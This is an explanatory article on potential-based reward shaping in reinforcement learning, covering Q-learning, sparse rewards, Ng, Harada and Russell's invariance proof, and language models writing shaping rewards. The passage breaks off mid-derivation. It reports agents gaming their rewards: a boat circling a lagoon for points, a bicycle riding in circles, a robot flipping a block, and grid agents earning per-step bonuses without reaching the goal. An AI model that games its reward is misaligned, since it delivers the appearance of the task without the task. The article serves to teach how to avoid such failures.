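# Potential-based reward shaping in reinforcement learning: designing potential functions and avoiding misaligned intermediate rewards

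## Rewards, policies and why designers add extra rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Reward shaping gives the agent extra rewards during training, on top of the ones that define its task, so that it learns faster. Designers usually attach these to steps that seem to lead towards the goal, but the agent may learn to collect the extra rewards and never do the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the extra rewards. They studied a form that avoids these bugs, called potential-based reward shaping. The designer assigns a number to each state, and the agent's extra reward is the discounted change in that number,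 which doesn't change which behaviour is best.

### A robot in a corridor

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. A robot stands in cell 0 of a long corridor. Its charging station is in cell 10, to the right. The corridor also continues to the left, where it is empty. At each step the robot moves one cell left or right. Moving into the charging station earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move earns 0.

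The *state* is the information the agent uses to make its choice, here the cell number. The *actions* are left and right. A *transition* is the change from one state to the next after an action. The *base reward* is the reward that defines the task before any extra rewards are added, here 1 for docking and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is a run from start to finish, and the state in which it ends is a *terminal state*.

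Moves in this corridor always succeed, but on a slippery floor "right" might work only eight times in ten, so the general definition uses probabilities. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor (explained below) and a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook, treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's battery could run flat on the way, the cell number alone would not be enough, and the designer would have to add the remaining charge to the state.

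The agent's aim is to maximise its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the charger docks on its tenth move and has a return of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. If it first takes one step the wrong way, it docks on its twelfth move and has a return of 0.9¹¹, about 0.31. Only the discount makes the shorter route better here. With γ = 1, the return is 1 however long the robot wanders, provided it eventually docks. Sutton and Barto illustrate this problem with an exercise in which a maze robot receives 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and shows no improvement. A common alternative is to give the robot a reward of −1 for every step until it escapes.

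A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state or, more generally, the probability of each action there. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Under the policy "always go right", the Q-values in cell 0 are the numbers just computed, 0.39 for right and 0.31 for left. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value in any state. An agent that has the Q-values of an optimal policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state, without planning ahead.

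Reward and value are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for shaping. Sutton and Barto describe a grid of 25 cells in which every move out of one cell earns a reward of 10, and every move out of another earns 5. For an agent that moves at random, with γ = 0.9, the first cell has a value of only 8.8, because leaving it puts the agent at the edge of the grid, where it tends to bump into the wall and receive negative rewards. The second cell has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because leaving it takes the agent to a cell with positive value.

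### How the agent learns Q-values

The robot starts out without any of these numbers. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, often all zero to begin with. After each move it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′ (it is zero if s′ is terminal). The expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the move's value. It adds the reward to the discounted value of the best next action, according to the current table. The term in square brackets is the difference between this estimate and the old entry, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the update removes.

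The agent typically chooses its moves with an ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated Q-value. In a finite process like the corridor, Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. This guarantee does not indicate how long convergence will take.

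### Sparse rewards and credit assignment

Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot first moves right from cell 0 to cell 1 and receives a reward of 0, so the updated entry is 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0. Every later update also gives 0 until the robot happens to dock. Until then all the entries are equal, so the greedy choice is random and the robot follows a random walk. Rewards are *sparse* when they have the same uninformative value almost everywhere and differ only in a few remote places.

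How long might the robot have to wait? Suppose the experimenter carries it back to cell 0 whenever it has not docked after N moves. An appendix to *Information Content Exploration* (2023) has the formula for a random walk that ends at least K cells to one side after N steps:

P = Σ C(N, i) / 2ᴺ, summed over whole numbers i from (N + K)/2 to N

C(N, i) is the number of ways to place i steps in the right direction among N. For K = 10 and N = 20 this comes to 2.1%. It slightly understates the robot's chances, because a walk that touches cell 10 and then drifts back also counts as docking. Each such walk has a mirror image, reflected at cell 10 from the moment of first contact, that ends beyond cell 10, so the correction is to add the probability of ending strictly beyond it. That brings the figure to 2.7%, or one episode in 38. Longer corridors are much worse, even when the time limit grows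 in step:

| Distance to the charger | Moves allowed | Chance of docking in one episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cells | 20 | 1 in 38 |
| 20 cells | 40 | 1 in 690 |
| 40 cells | 80 | 1 in 177,000 |

A wrong step in the corridor wastes only two moves, and with 400 moves instead of 20 the robot would reach cell 10 in about 62% of episodes. Many tasks leave no time for wrong steps. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses an example navigation task in which the agent has exactly the 13 steps it needs to reach the goal without a detour. With A actions and H steps to get right, ε-greedy exploration needs on the order of Aᴴ samples, or about 67 million for four actions and 13 steps. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) finds the same exponential growth for a chain of states with a single reward at the far end,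 and compares the chain to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for being hard to explore.

The robot has to reach the charger repeatedly before the reward affects the entries for distant cells. The first time it docks, the update changes only the entry for "right" in cell 9, from 0 to 0.5. The entry for cell 8 changes the next time the robot steps from 8 to 9, when it becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. If the robot walks straight to the charger each time, the updates extend back one cell per episode and reach cell 0 on the tenth arrival.

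This slow spread is part of the *credit assignment* problem, which means working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They say this is difficult because of delay, but also because different sequences of actions can lead to the same state and many actions have no influence on the outcome. They add that the mathematical nature of credit is still poorly understood.

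### Extra rewards along the way

The designer of the corridor task knows that the charger is to the right, but the robot can only find this out by luck. The designer can pass this knowledge on through an *intermediate reward*, a reward for a step that the designer thinks leads towards the goal. In one version of its 13-step task, *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* places a "breadcrumb" every B steps along the shortest path, each worth a small reward the first time the agent reaches it. An agent with a poor policy is then always missing either a breadcrumb or the goal, and it can reach the missing one by changing at most B of its actions. With B = 3, the agent has to find three correct moves in a row by chance instead of thirteen.

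*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) also tested exploration on a chain of states with a reward only at the end. The time ε-greedy exploration took to find the goal grew exponentially with the chain's length. Adding a penalty of −1 to a random share of the other states helped ε-greedy, and a larger share helped more, presumably because the penalties make places the agent has visited look worse than places it has not. The study's own method, EMU-Q, rewards exploration separately from the task. It performed equally well at every share of penalized states, and its search time grew only in proportion to the chain's length. So intermediate rewards help most when exploration is close to random, and an agent that explores more effectively may have little use for them.

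In general terms, a *shaping reward* F is an extra reward that the designer adds to the base reward during training. It may depend on the state, the action and the next state, and it goes into the Q-learning update right beside r:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the designer sets F to 0.1 for a move to the right and −0.1 for a move to the left. The robot's first move to the right in cell 0 now raises the entry for that move from 0 to 0.05, and a first move to the left would lower the other entry to −0.05. A single try in either direction is enough to make the two entries differ, long before the robot gets near the charger.

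*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes this arrangement formally. The agent trains on a modified process M′, identical to the original process M except that its reward is R + F, and the designer then uses the resulting policy in M. Whether this is a good idea depends on whether a policy that is optimal in M′ is also optimal in M, and whether the agent learns an optimal policy sooner with F than without it.

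Whether F preserves the optimal policies and whether it speeds up learning are separate questions. An F of zero everywhere, for example, preserves the optimal policies but doesn't speed up learning. A flat bonus of 0.2 for every move changes the optimal policy in the corridor task, even though it favours no direction. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks about forever collects 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while one that goes straight to the charger gets about 1.7, including the bonus, because docking ends the episode and the bonuses stop. The best policy in M′ is therefore never to dock. The same bonus would do no harm in a task that never ends, because it would raise the value of every state equally. Designers have made less obvious mistakes in practice, including one that led a simulated bicycle to learn to ride in circles.

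Sutton and Barto prefer to keep such hints out of the reward. They argue that a reward should tell the agent what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may find ways to capture pieces and lose the game. This warning applies to any F whose effect on the optimal policy nobody has checked. Sutton and Barto would instead put prior knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. Still, an extra reward is convenient because, unlike these alternatives, it works with any learning algorithm, including those that keep no table of values to fill in beforehand.

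### When several agents learn

All of this assumes a single learner. A *stochastic game* extends the Markov decision process to several agents. In each state, every agent chooses an action, their combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. A *joint policy* consists of every agent's policy. It is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy.

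The simplest case has one state and one round. Two robots, A and B, each choose between a heavy crate, which takes two robots to lift, and a pile of small boxes, which either robot can carry alone. Each cell of the table lists A's reward first.

| | B chooses the crate | B chooses the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses the crate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A chooses the boxes** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both robots choose the crate, neither gains by switching, since a robot that switches gets 3 instead of 4. If both choose the boxes, neither gains by switching, since a robot alone at the crate gets 0. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, although one is better for both robots.

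A's optimal policy therefore depends on what B does. The crate is the better choice for A only if B goes there more than three-quarters of the time. B is also learning, so B's policy may have changed since A estimated its Q-values. A Markov decision process can have several optimal policies, but they all have the same value in every state, so it doesn't matter which one the agent finds. Equilibria, by contrast, can differ in the returns they give, and in other games different equilibria are best for different agents. With several learners, there are therefore two questions about F, whether it changes the set of equilibria and whether it changes which one the agents reach.

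## How rewards for intermediate steps produce unintended behaviour

Rewarding an agent for intermediate steps towards a goal can go wrong in at least four ways. The agent may be able to collect the same bonus repeatedly by moving in a loop. The bonuses may add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. A bonus for every step can give the agent more total reward if it delays finishing. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once may lead it to take a worse route or reach a worse outcome. Real cases often combine several of these problems, and it isn't always clear whether the agent found the best policy for the reward it received or got stuck on a poor one.

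### A loop in a chain of four states

Klassen shows the loop in its simplest form, with four states in a row and a goal at the end. The agent starts in the first state and can step forward or back. Each step between states gives a reward of −1, and the final step, from the fourth state into the goal, gives 100. Going straight to the goal takes three steps between states and then the final step, for a total reward of 97 without discounting.

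Now the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step between states. A forward step nets +2 and a backward step still costs 1, so a round trip between the first two states nets +1. Klassen's version has no discounting, which means that an agent shuttling back and forth for ever collects an unlimited return, and the 100 at the goal becomes irrelevant. With a discount factor the two policies have finite returns:

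- straight to the goal: 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³
- shuttling for ever: 2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Policy | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, no bonus | 94 | 97 |
| Shuttling for ever, no bonus | −100 | −1,000 |
| Straight to the goal, with bonus | 103 | 106 |
| Shuttling for ever, with bonus | 51 | 501 |

The bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 it makes shuttling forever better than reaching the goal. The goal's reward of 100 arrives on the fourth step, so discounting barely reduces it in either case. Shuttling earns about half a point per step, and the discount weights of an endless run add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Shuttling forever is therefore worth about 50 points at the lower discount factor and about 500 at the higher one.

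The same thing is visible in a single decision. Suppose the agent is in the fourth state, one step from the goal, and considers going back once before finishing. The round trip earns 2γ − 1, a little under 1 point. It also delays the 100 by two steps, which costs 100(1 − γ²). That is about 2 points at γ = 0.99, so the detour loses. At γ = 0.999 it is only 0.2 points, so the detour wins, and when the agent gets back to the fourth state the next detour wins too. The two sides balance at a γ of about 0.995. (Above that, the best policy is in fact to walk to the fourth state first and shuttle at that end of the chain, which is worth about 504 at γ = 0.999, since the agent picks up three forward bonuses before its first step back.)

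This is awkward for designers, who usually choose γ for other reasons. A value close to 1 suits tasks with distant goals, where designers are also most tempted to use shaping.

The step penalty offers some protection, since a round trip with a bonus of b nets b − 2, and shuttling back and forth in this chain therefore loses reward when b is below 2. In a task without step penalties, any repeatable bonus creates a loop with positive net reward, though the loop may not be worth more than reaching the goal. The obvious fix is to subtract 3 from the reward for each backward step, and potential-based shaping turns that idea into a general rule.

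### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known real example of a reward loop comes from a simulated bicycle at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. Balancing the bicycle needed no shaping. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent whose only reward was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. It learned to stay up for 1,000 seconds after about 500 falls, averaged over 40 agents. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Because an untrained agent fell almost at once, every attempt ended in feedback, and the base reward wasn't sparse enough to hinder learning.

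In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle while riding to a goal 1,000 metres away. An agent that can barely stay upright will not reach a goal that far away by chance, so they rewarded it for riding closer but did not penalise it for riding away. In the passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres "around the starting point". Some retellings wrongly say that it circled the goal.

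One would also expect this reward to produce circling around the start. The bicycle earns rewards on the half of each lap where it approaches the target, and moves away without penalty on the other half. If the reward was proportional to the metres gained, a lap with a radius of 20 to 50 metres earned 40 to 100 metres' worth, and the agent could match the reward for the whole ride in 10 to 25 laps. Per metre ridden, circling earned only about a third as much as riding straight (the diameter of a circle divided by its circumference). But, as in the chain, the agent can keep circling indefinitely, while the ride to the target ends.

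Circles of a certain radius are very stable for a bicycle, and the agent was also being taught to balance, so it may have circled partly because this kept the bicycle from falling. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the task. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that they tuned the shaping function by hand to get an acceptable trade-off between balance and direction. He gives this need for tuning as the motive for his own work on shaping functions that the agent partly learns.

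### Bonuses that outweigh the goal

In a soccer example, the designer wants a robot to score and adds a reward for getting the ball. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) describe the resulting agent as one that "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually and never trying to score. The slides give no source or numbers, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence.

Some arithmetic shows why the bonus is so hard to set. If the agent can collect a bonus b every k steps for ever, the stream is worth roughly

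b / (k(1 − γ))

Suppose a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, γ is 0.999, and the vibrating robot touches the ball on every second step. With a bonus of 0.01 per touch, vibrating forever has a discounted return of about 5. The designer would have to keep the bonus below 0.002 to make even an immediate goal worth more than vibrating, and discounting reduces the value of a goal that takes a hundred steps to set up to about 0.9. A bonus that small may no longer speed up learning much. This is one reason why the scales of the rewards are hard to balance in practice, as Parr says they are.

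OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

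OpenAI's racing agent trained on the game's own score, which the game's makers had designed for human players who already want to win, and it learned to circle and hit targets instead of racing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents this as a failure of reward shaping, in which a shaping reward for hitting the targets changed the optimal policy. However, OpenAI had not added that reward to an existing reward for finishing. The targets are intermediate rewards only in the sense that hitting them normally goes along with getting round the course. Because the score included no base reward for finishing, the researchers needed to add one, and changing the size of the reward for targets would not have fixed the problem.

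### Bonuses the agent can earn only once

A natural defence against loops is to give each bonus only once per episode, as a milestone. This caps the total, so the agent can't collect bonuses indefinitely. The bonuses can still change which way of doing the task yields the most reward.

A milestone reward can make an agent prefer a worse route or outcome. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and can take a route of 10 steps or one of 14. The designer has the longer route in mind and places a milestone worth 5 points on it. Without discounting, the shorter route returns −10 and the longer one −9, so the robot takes the detour. Similarly, if one door gives a reward of 10 and another gives 8, a milestone worth 3 on the way to the second door raises its total to 11, and the agent chooses the wrong door. These errors are harder to notice than a bicycle going in circles, because the robot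 still delivers its parcel and a designer who checks only the success rate won't see the problem.

A milestone is safest when every successful run has to pass it. If the robot needs a key to open the only door to the goal, every successful run earns a one-time bonus for picking up the key, so the bonus can favour one successful route over another only through its timing. The designer must know enough about the task to be sure that the goal can't be reached without passing the milestone.

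The test for a milestone can also be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block is stacked. The agent instead flipped the red block over, which also raises its bottom face and is much easier than stacking. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a mistake in describing the outcome, separate from bad shaping, and suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the red block line up with the blue one. Similarly, an agent rewarded for reaching a milestone learns to satisfy the test the designer wrote, and the intended step may be only one way to do so.

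### Bonuses for every step

Parr's slides also contain a bicycle example, different from the Copenhagen experiment, in which the designer adds a reward for staying balanced. The agent must balance to get anywhere, but it earns this reward on every step of the ride. The accumulated balancing rewards may exceed the reward for arriving, and if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to keep circling safely. The flat bonus in the corridor task likewise gave the agent a higher return for never finishing.

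Penalizing every step has the opposite fault, because it can favour ending the episode early over reaching the goal. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and gains 5 points for reaching its charger, which is 10 steps away and ends the episode. Going there gives a return of −5 without discounting. If a pit 2 steps away also ends the episode, falling into it gives −2, so the robot gets a higher return from the pit than from the charger.

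In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues had language models write the shaping rewards. One of the tasks, DoorKey-8×8, is a small grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. One generated reward function gave the agent a bonus of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent accumulated a high reward by walking in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes.

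By a rough estimate, the bonus of 0.02 per forward step made walking in circles more rewarding than going to the goal. The experiment used γ = 0.99, so receiving 0.02 at every step forever gives a discounted return of 2. If two-thirds of the circling agent's actions are forward steps and the rest are turns, its return is about 1.3. Reaching the goal in this family of grid worlds gives a reward of at most 1, and an agent that gets there in 20 actions has a discounted return of at most about 1.2, including the forward bonuses on the way.

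### Rewards written by language models

Wang and colleagues studied why rewards written by language models fail and whether a model can repair them, given information about what went wrong. In their main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a Python function from a description of the task, and the function returned the reward for each step. An agent then trained on that reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of keeping a table of Q-values. They used nine grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection and four simulated robot tasks, mostly with ten training runs per condition and a new reward function for each run.

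They compared rewards that the model wrote in one attempt, rewards that it refined over several rounds, rewards written by hand, and no shaping. In the refinement procedure, the agent first trains on the generated reward for 500 episodes. The model then receives its own code, the success rate, the average reward and a diagnosis, and writes a new version. After up to three rounds, the agent starts afresh and trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes. Success rates over the last 100 episodes in five of the grid worlds were as follows.

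| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Refined | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped in the first three tasks, where the agent has to do several things in order, such as fetching a key and opening a door. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where it mainly has to find its way, every kind of shaping gave a lower average than no shaping. In LavaGap, the shortfall was smaller than the spread between runs for the refined and handwritten rewards, but for the rewards written in one attempt it was 26 percentage points, more than that spread. An agent that already reaches the goal fairly often has less to gain from shaping rewards, and bad ones can still make it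 perform worse.

Results for one attempt on DoorKey-8×8 vary widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, as would happen if some reward functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. To find out whether the reward functions or randomness in training caused the spread, Wang and colleagues trained agents on all 25 combinations of five functions and five random seeds. They estimated that the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance, with an uncertainty interval from 66% to 100%.

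The generated functions had two common faults. One was "reward flooding", in which bonuses for every step far outweigh the reward for completing the task. The other was misunderstanding the task's interface, for example by treating the numbers that stand for turning and moving forward as compass directions. Occasionally the bonuses were too small to guide the agent. Only flooding is a failure of the kind described above. Using the wrong action numbers is an ordinary programming bug, although its effect on the agent can be just as strange.

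One of the DoorKey functions shows how the repair works. The first version gave 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. The two one-time bonuses are harmless in this task because every successful run collects both. The third bonus is worth up to 1 if the agent collects it forever at γ = 0.99, as much as the goal. This version reached 29% success in the probe. The model then replaced the bonus for holding the key with one for progress across the grid, and the next probe reached 67%. A further revision reached 78%. The final version also dropped the continuing bonuses for exploration, and the agent succeeded in 99% of episodes after full training.

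The diagnosis is crude. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, the program reports possible reward hacking, where the agent may be earning reward without doing the task. If the reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it reports that the shaping may be too weak. The first rule would catch the circling agent, but it also flags agents that are making progress and don't yet reach the goal often. When Wang and colleagues switched this rule off for KeyCorridor, success rose from 71% to 100%, in a test with only three runs. The rule failed completely on two simulated running tasks that have no success signal. The recorded success rate was always zero, so the program reported reward hacking in every round, and the model kept deleting useful parts of its reward.

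Most of the improvement seems to have come from a fixed list of common mistakes, not from the diagnosis of the particular run. When the model received only the numbers and a request for something better, the success rate was 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Providing the list without any diagnosis raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%.

A stricter test supports this. Wang and colleagues gave three models (Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) a complete description of the interface and a warning against repeated bonuses before their first attempt. Haiku's first attempts reached 79.2% on DoorKey-8×8 and 52.1% on KeyCorridor, well above the earlier figures. Refinement then raised the average in five of six combinations of model and task, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Opus 5 gained the most, from 84.2% to 99.9%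 on KeyCorridor. With ten runs per combination and such variable results, the study can't rule out a real benefit from refinement. But it suggests that warning the model against repeated bonuses from the start could have avoided much of the trouble.

### A changed optimum or a stuck learner

An agent may go in circles for either of two reasons. The shaping reward may have changed the optimum, so that circling has the highest return in the modified process. Or finishing the task may still have the highest return, but the agent hasn't learned this because circling is the best policy it has found so far. In that case it is in a *local optimum*, a policy that small changes don't improve.

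The chain can produce both. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal is the better choice, but a Q-learning agent may learn to shuttle between the third and fourth states before it has ever taken the final step. In the fourth state, its Q-value for going back is then about 49 and its Q-value for the final step is still 0, so the greedy choice is to go back. With a step size of 0.1, each random try of the final step closes a tenth of the gap to 100, raising that Q-value to 10, 19, 27 and so on. On the seventh try it reaches 52, which exceeds the Q-value for going back, and from then on the agent finishes. With γ = 0.999, the Q-value for going back is about 499 and the Q-value for the final step can never rise above 100, so the greedy choice is still to go back however often the agent tries the final step.

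More exploration or longer training can therefore free a stuck learner, although in a large task the seven lucky tries might each need a long run of correct moves. Neither helps when the intermediate rewards have changed the optimal policy. A better learning algorithm may even make matters worse, because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it can find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. A designer who tests a flawed reward with a weak agent could therefore see the intended behaviour at first, and discover the loop only after switching to a stronger agent.

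To check whether the agent is stuck or the reward is at fault, the designer can write or demonstrate a policy that does the task and calculate its return with the shaping reward included. If that return is higher than the agent's, the agent is stuck, and if it is lower, the reward is at fault. The reward was at fault in the boat race, because OpenAI reports that the circling boat scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. By the estimate above, the reward is probably also at fault for the DoorKey agent that received 0.02 per forward step. The bicycle case is less clear. Randløv and Alstrøm correctly wrote that their reward function "actually rewarded" the circling, but this doesn't show that circling was worth more than a safe ride to the target. An agent that had only just learned to balance may not have been capable of that ride.

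Wang and colleagues' diagnostic rule can't make this distinction either, since a high shaped reward with few successes fits both explanations. It also fits an agent that is still learning. This may be partly why the rule did harm on KeyCorridor, where the reward appeared to need rewriting when the agent needed more time to learn from it.

Shaping rewards can also disrupt learning when no unintended behaviour earns more reward than the intended one. Laud trained a simulated two-legged walker and found in preliminary tests that its behaviour thrashed. When an action had an unlucky outcome, the large shaping reward was a misleading measure of the action's value, and the learner overreacted. Dividing the shaping rewards by four made them typically smaller than the base rewards and reduced the thrashing. After 10,000 episodes, the walker covered more than 10 metres on average with shaping and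 less than 8 without it. Shaping helped even though the function was not potential-based and so was not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

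## The potential-based form and why it leaves optimal policies unchanged

The bonus in the four-state chain created a profitable loop because the agent gained 3 points for each step forward and lost nothing extra for stepping back. Potential-based reward shaping makes it give the points back. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns each state a number for how promising it is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping reward

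F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is the discounted change in potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this F to the base reward leaves the optimal policies the same, a property that goes by the name of policy invariance. The proof works for any base reward and any transition probabilities, and the designer is almost free in choosing Φ. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result from 1975. Ng, Harada and Russell added a partial converse, that no other form of F is safe in every task.

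Klassen repairs the chain by giving its four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with γ = 1. The goal also has a potential of 9, so the reward for the final step is still 100.

| | No shaping | Bonus of 3 for forward steps | Potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Round trip | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

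A round trip now costs 2 points, exactly as it did without shaping. The agent still earns 2 points for its first step forward, so it gets the same early hint as before. The straight route totals 106 instead of 97 because the potential rises by 9 between the first state and the goal, and every other route between them gains the same 9 points. (The usual rule is to give terminal states a potential of zero. The final step would then pay 91, and the total would be 97 again.)

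The γ in the formula matters whenever the agent discounts future rewards. Without it, F would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Stepping from a potential of 0 up to 3 would add 3 points, and stepping back would subtract 3 points one step later, when they count for only 3γ. The agent would gain a little from each round trip. With the γ, the step up adds only 3γ, so the two amounts cancel.

### Adding up the shaping rewards

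The first proof adds up the shaping rewards along a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between each appear twice with opposite signs, so they drop out. A sum that collapses in this way is a telescoping sum. If G is the return from the base reward alone and G′ the return with shaping, then after T steps

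G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's policy doesn't affect Φ(s₀), because the agent hasn't acted yet. In an endless run, the other term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a run that ends, it is zero if the terminal state has a potential of zero. Either way, G′ = G − Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from the return of every policy starting from s₀, which doesn't change which policy is best.

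With finitely many states Φ is always bounded, but *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) points out that an infinite state space can cause problems because Φ may be unbounded. Suppose a robot starts at cell 0 of a corridor that extends endlessly to the right, and cell n has potential 1/γⁿ. Discounting multiplies the leftover term by γ at each step, but a robot that always walks right also multiplies the potential by 1/γ, so the leftover stays at 1. Its shaping rewards add up to 0, while those of a robot that shuttles between cells 0 and 1 add up to −1. The shaping reward therefore favours walking right by 1, which could change the optimal policy.

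The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to lift a weight against gravity depends only on its starting and ending heights. Jenner and colleagues make the comparison exact by developing a version of calculus with discounting, in which F is the gradient of Φ. Unlike in physics, the number of steps also matters, because a longer path discounts the final potential more heavily.

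### What a loop earns

A common explanation of the theorem is that a loop earns no shaping reward. This is true of the total when γ = 1, but with discounting it is wrong. For a loop of L steps that starts and ends in s₀, the telescoping sum is

(γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀)

In the chain with γ = 0.99, moving from the fourth state to the third gives a shaping reward of −3.06, and moving back gives 2.91, for a discounted total of −0.18. The total is positive when the starting state has a negative potential. For example, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of −10 receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step.

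Unlike the bicycle's circles, this gains the agent nothing. If the agent stands still forever, its discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. They also add up to 10 if it walks to a goal with a potential of 0, however long the route. From s₀, the discounted shaping rewards always total −Φ(s₀). After a loop of L steps, the agent is back in s₀ with the same total ahead, now discounted by γᴸ, and this delay reduces the total by exactly what the agent earned on the loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the same correction. Single steps in a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

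### Subtracting the potential from the Q-values

The second proof, which Klassen sets out, doesn't follow trajectories at all. It starts from the Bellman equation, which the optimal Q-values of any Markov decision process satisfy:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E stands for the average over the possible next states, and the expression in brackets is the same estimate that the Q-learning update uses. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

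Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The Φ(s′) can go inside the maximum because it is the same for every next action. The two terms after r are the shaping reward F. Writing Q′(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

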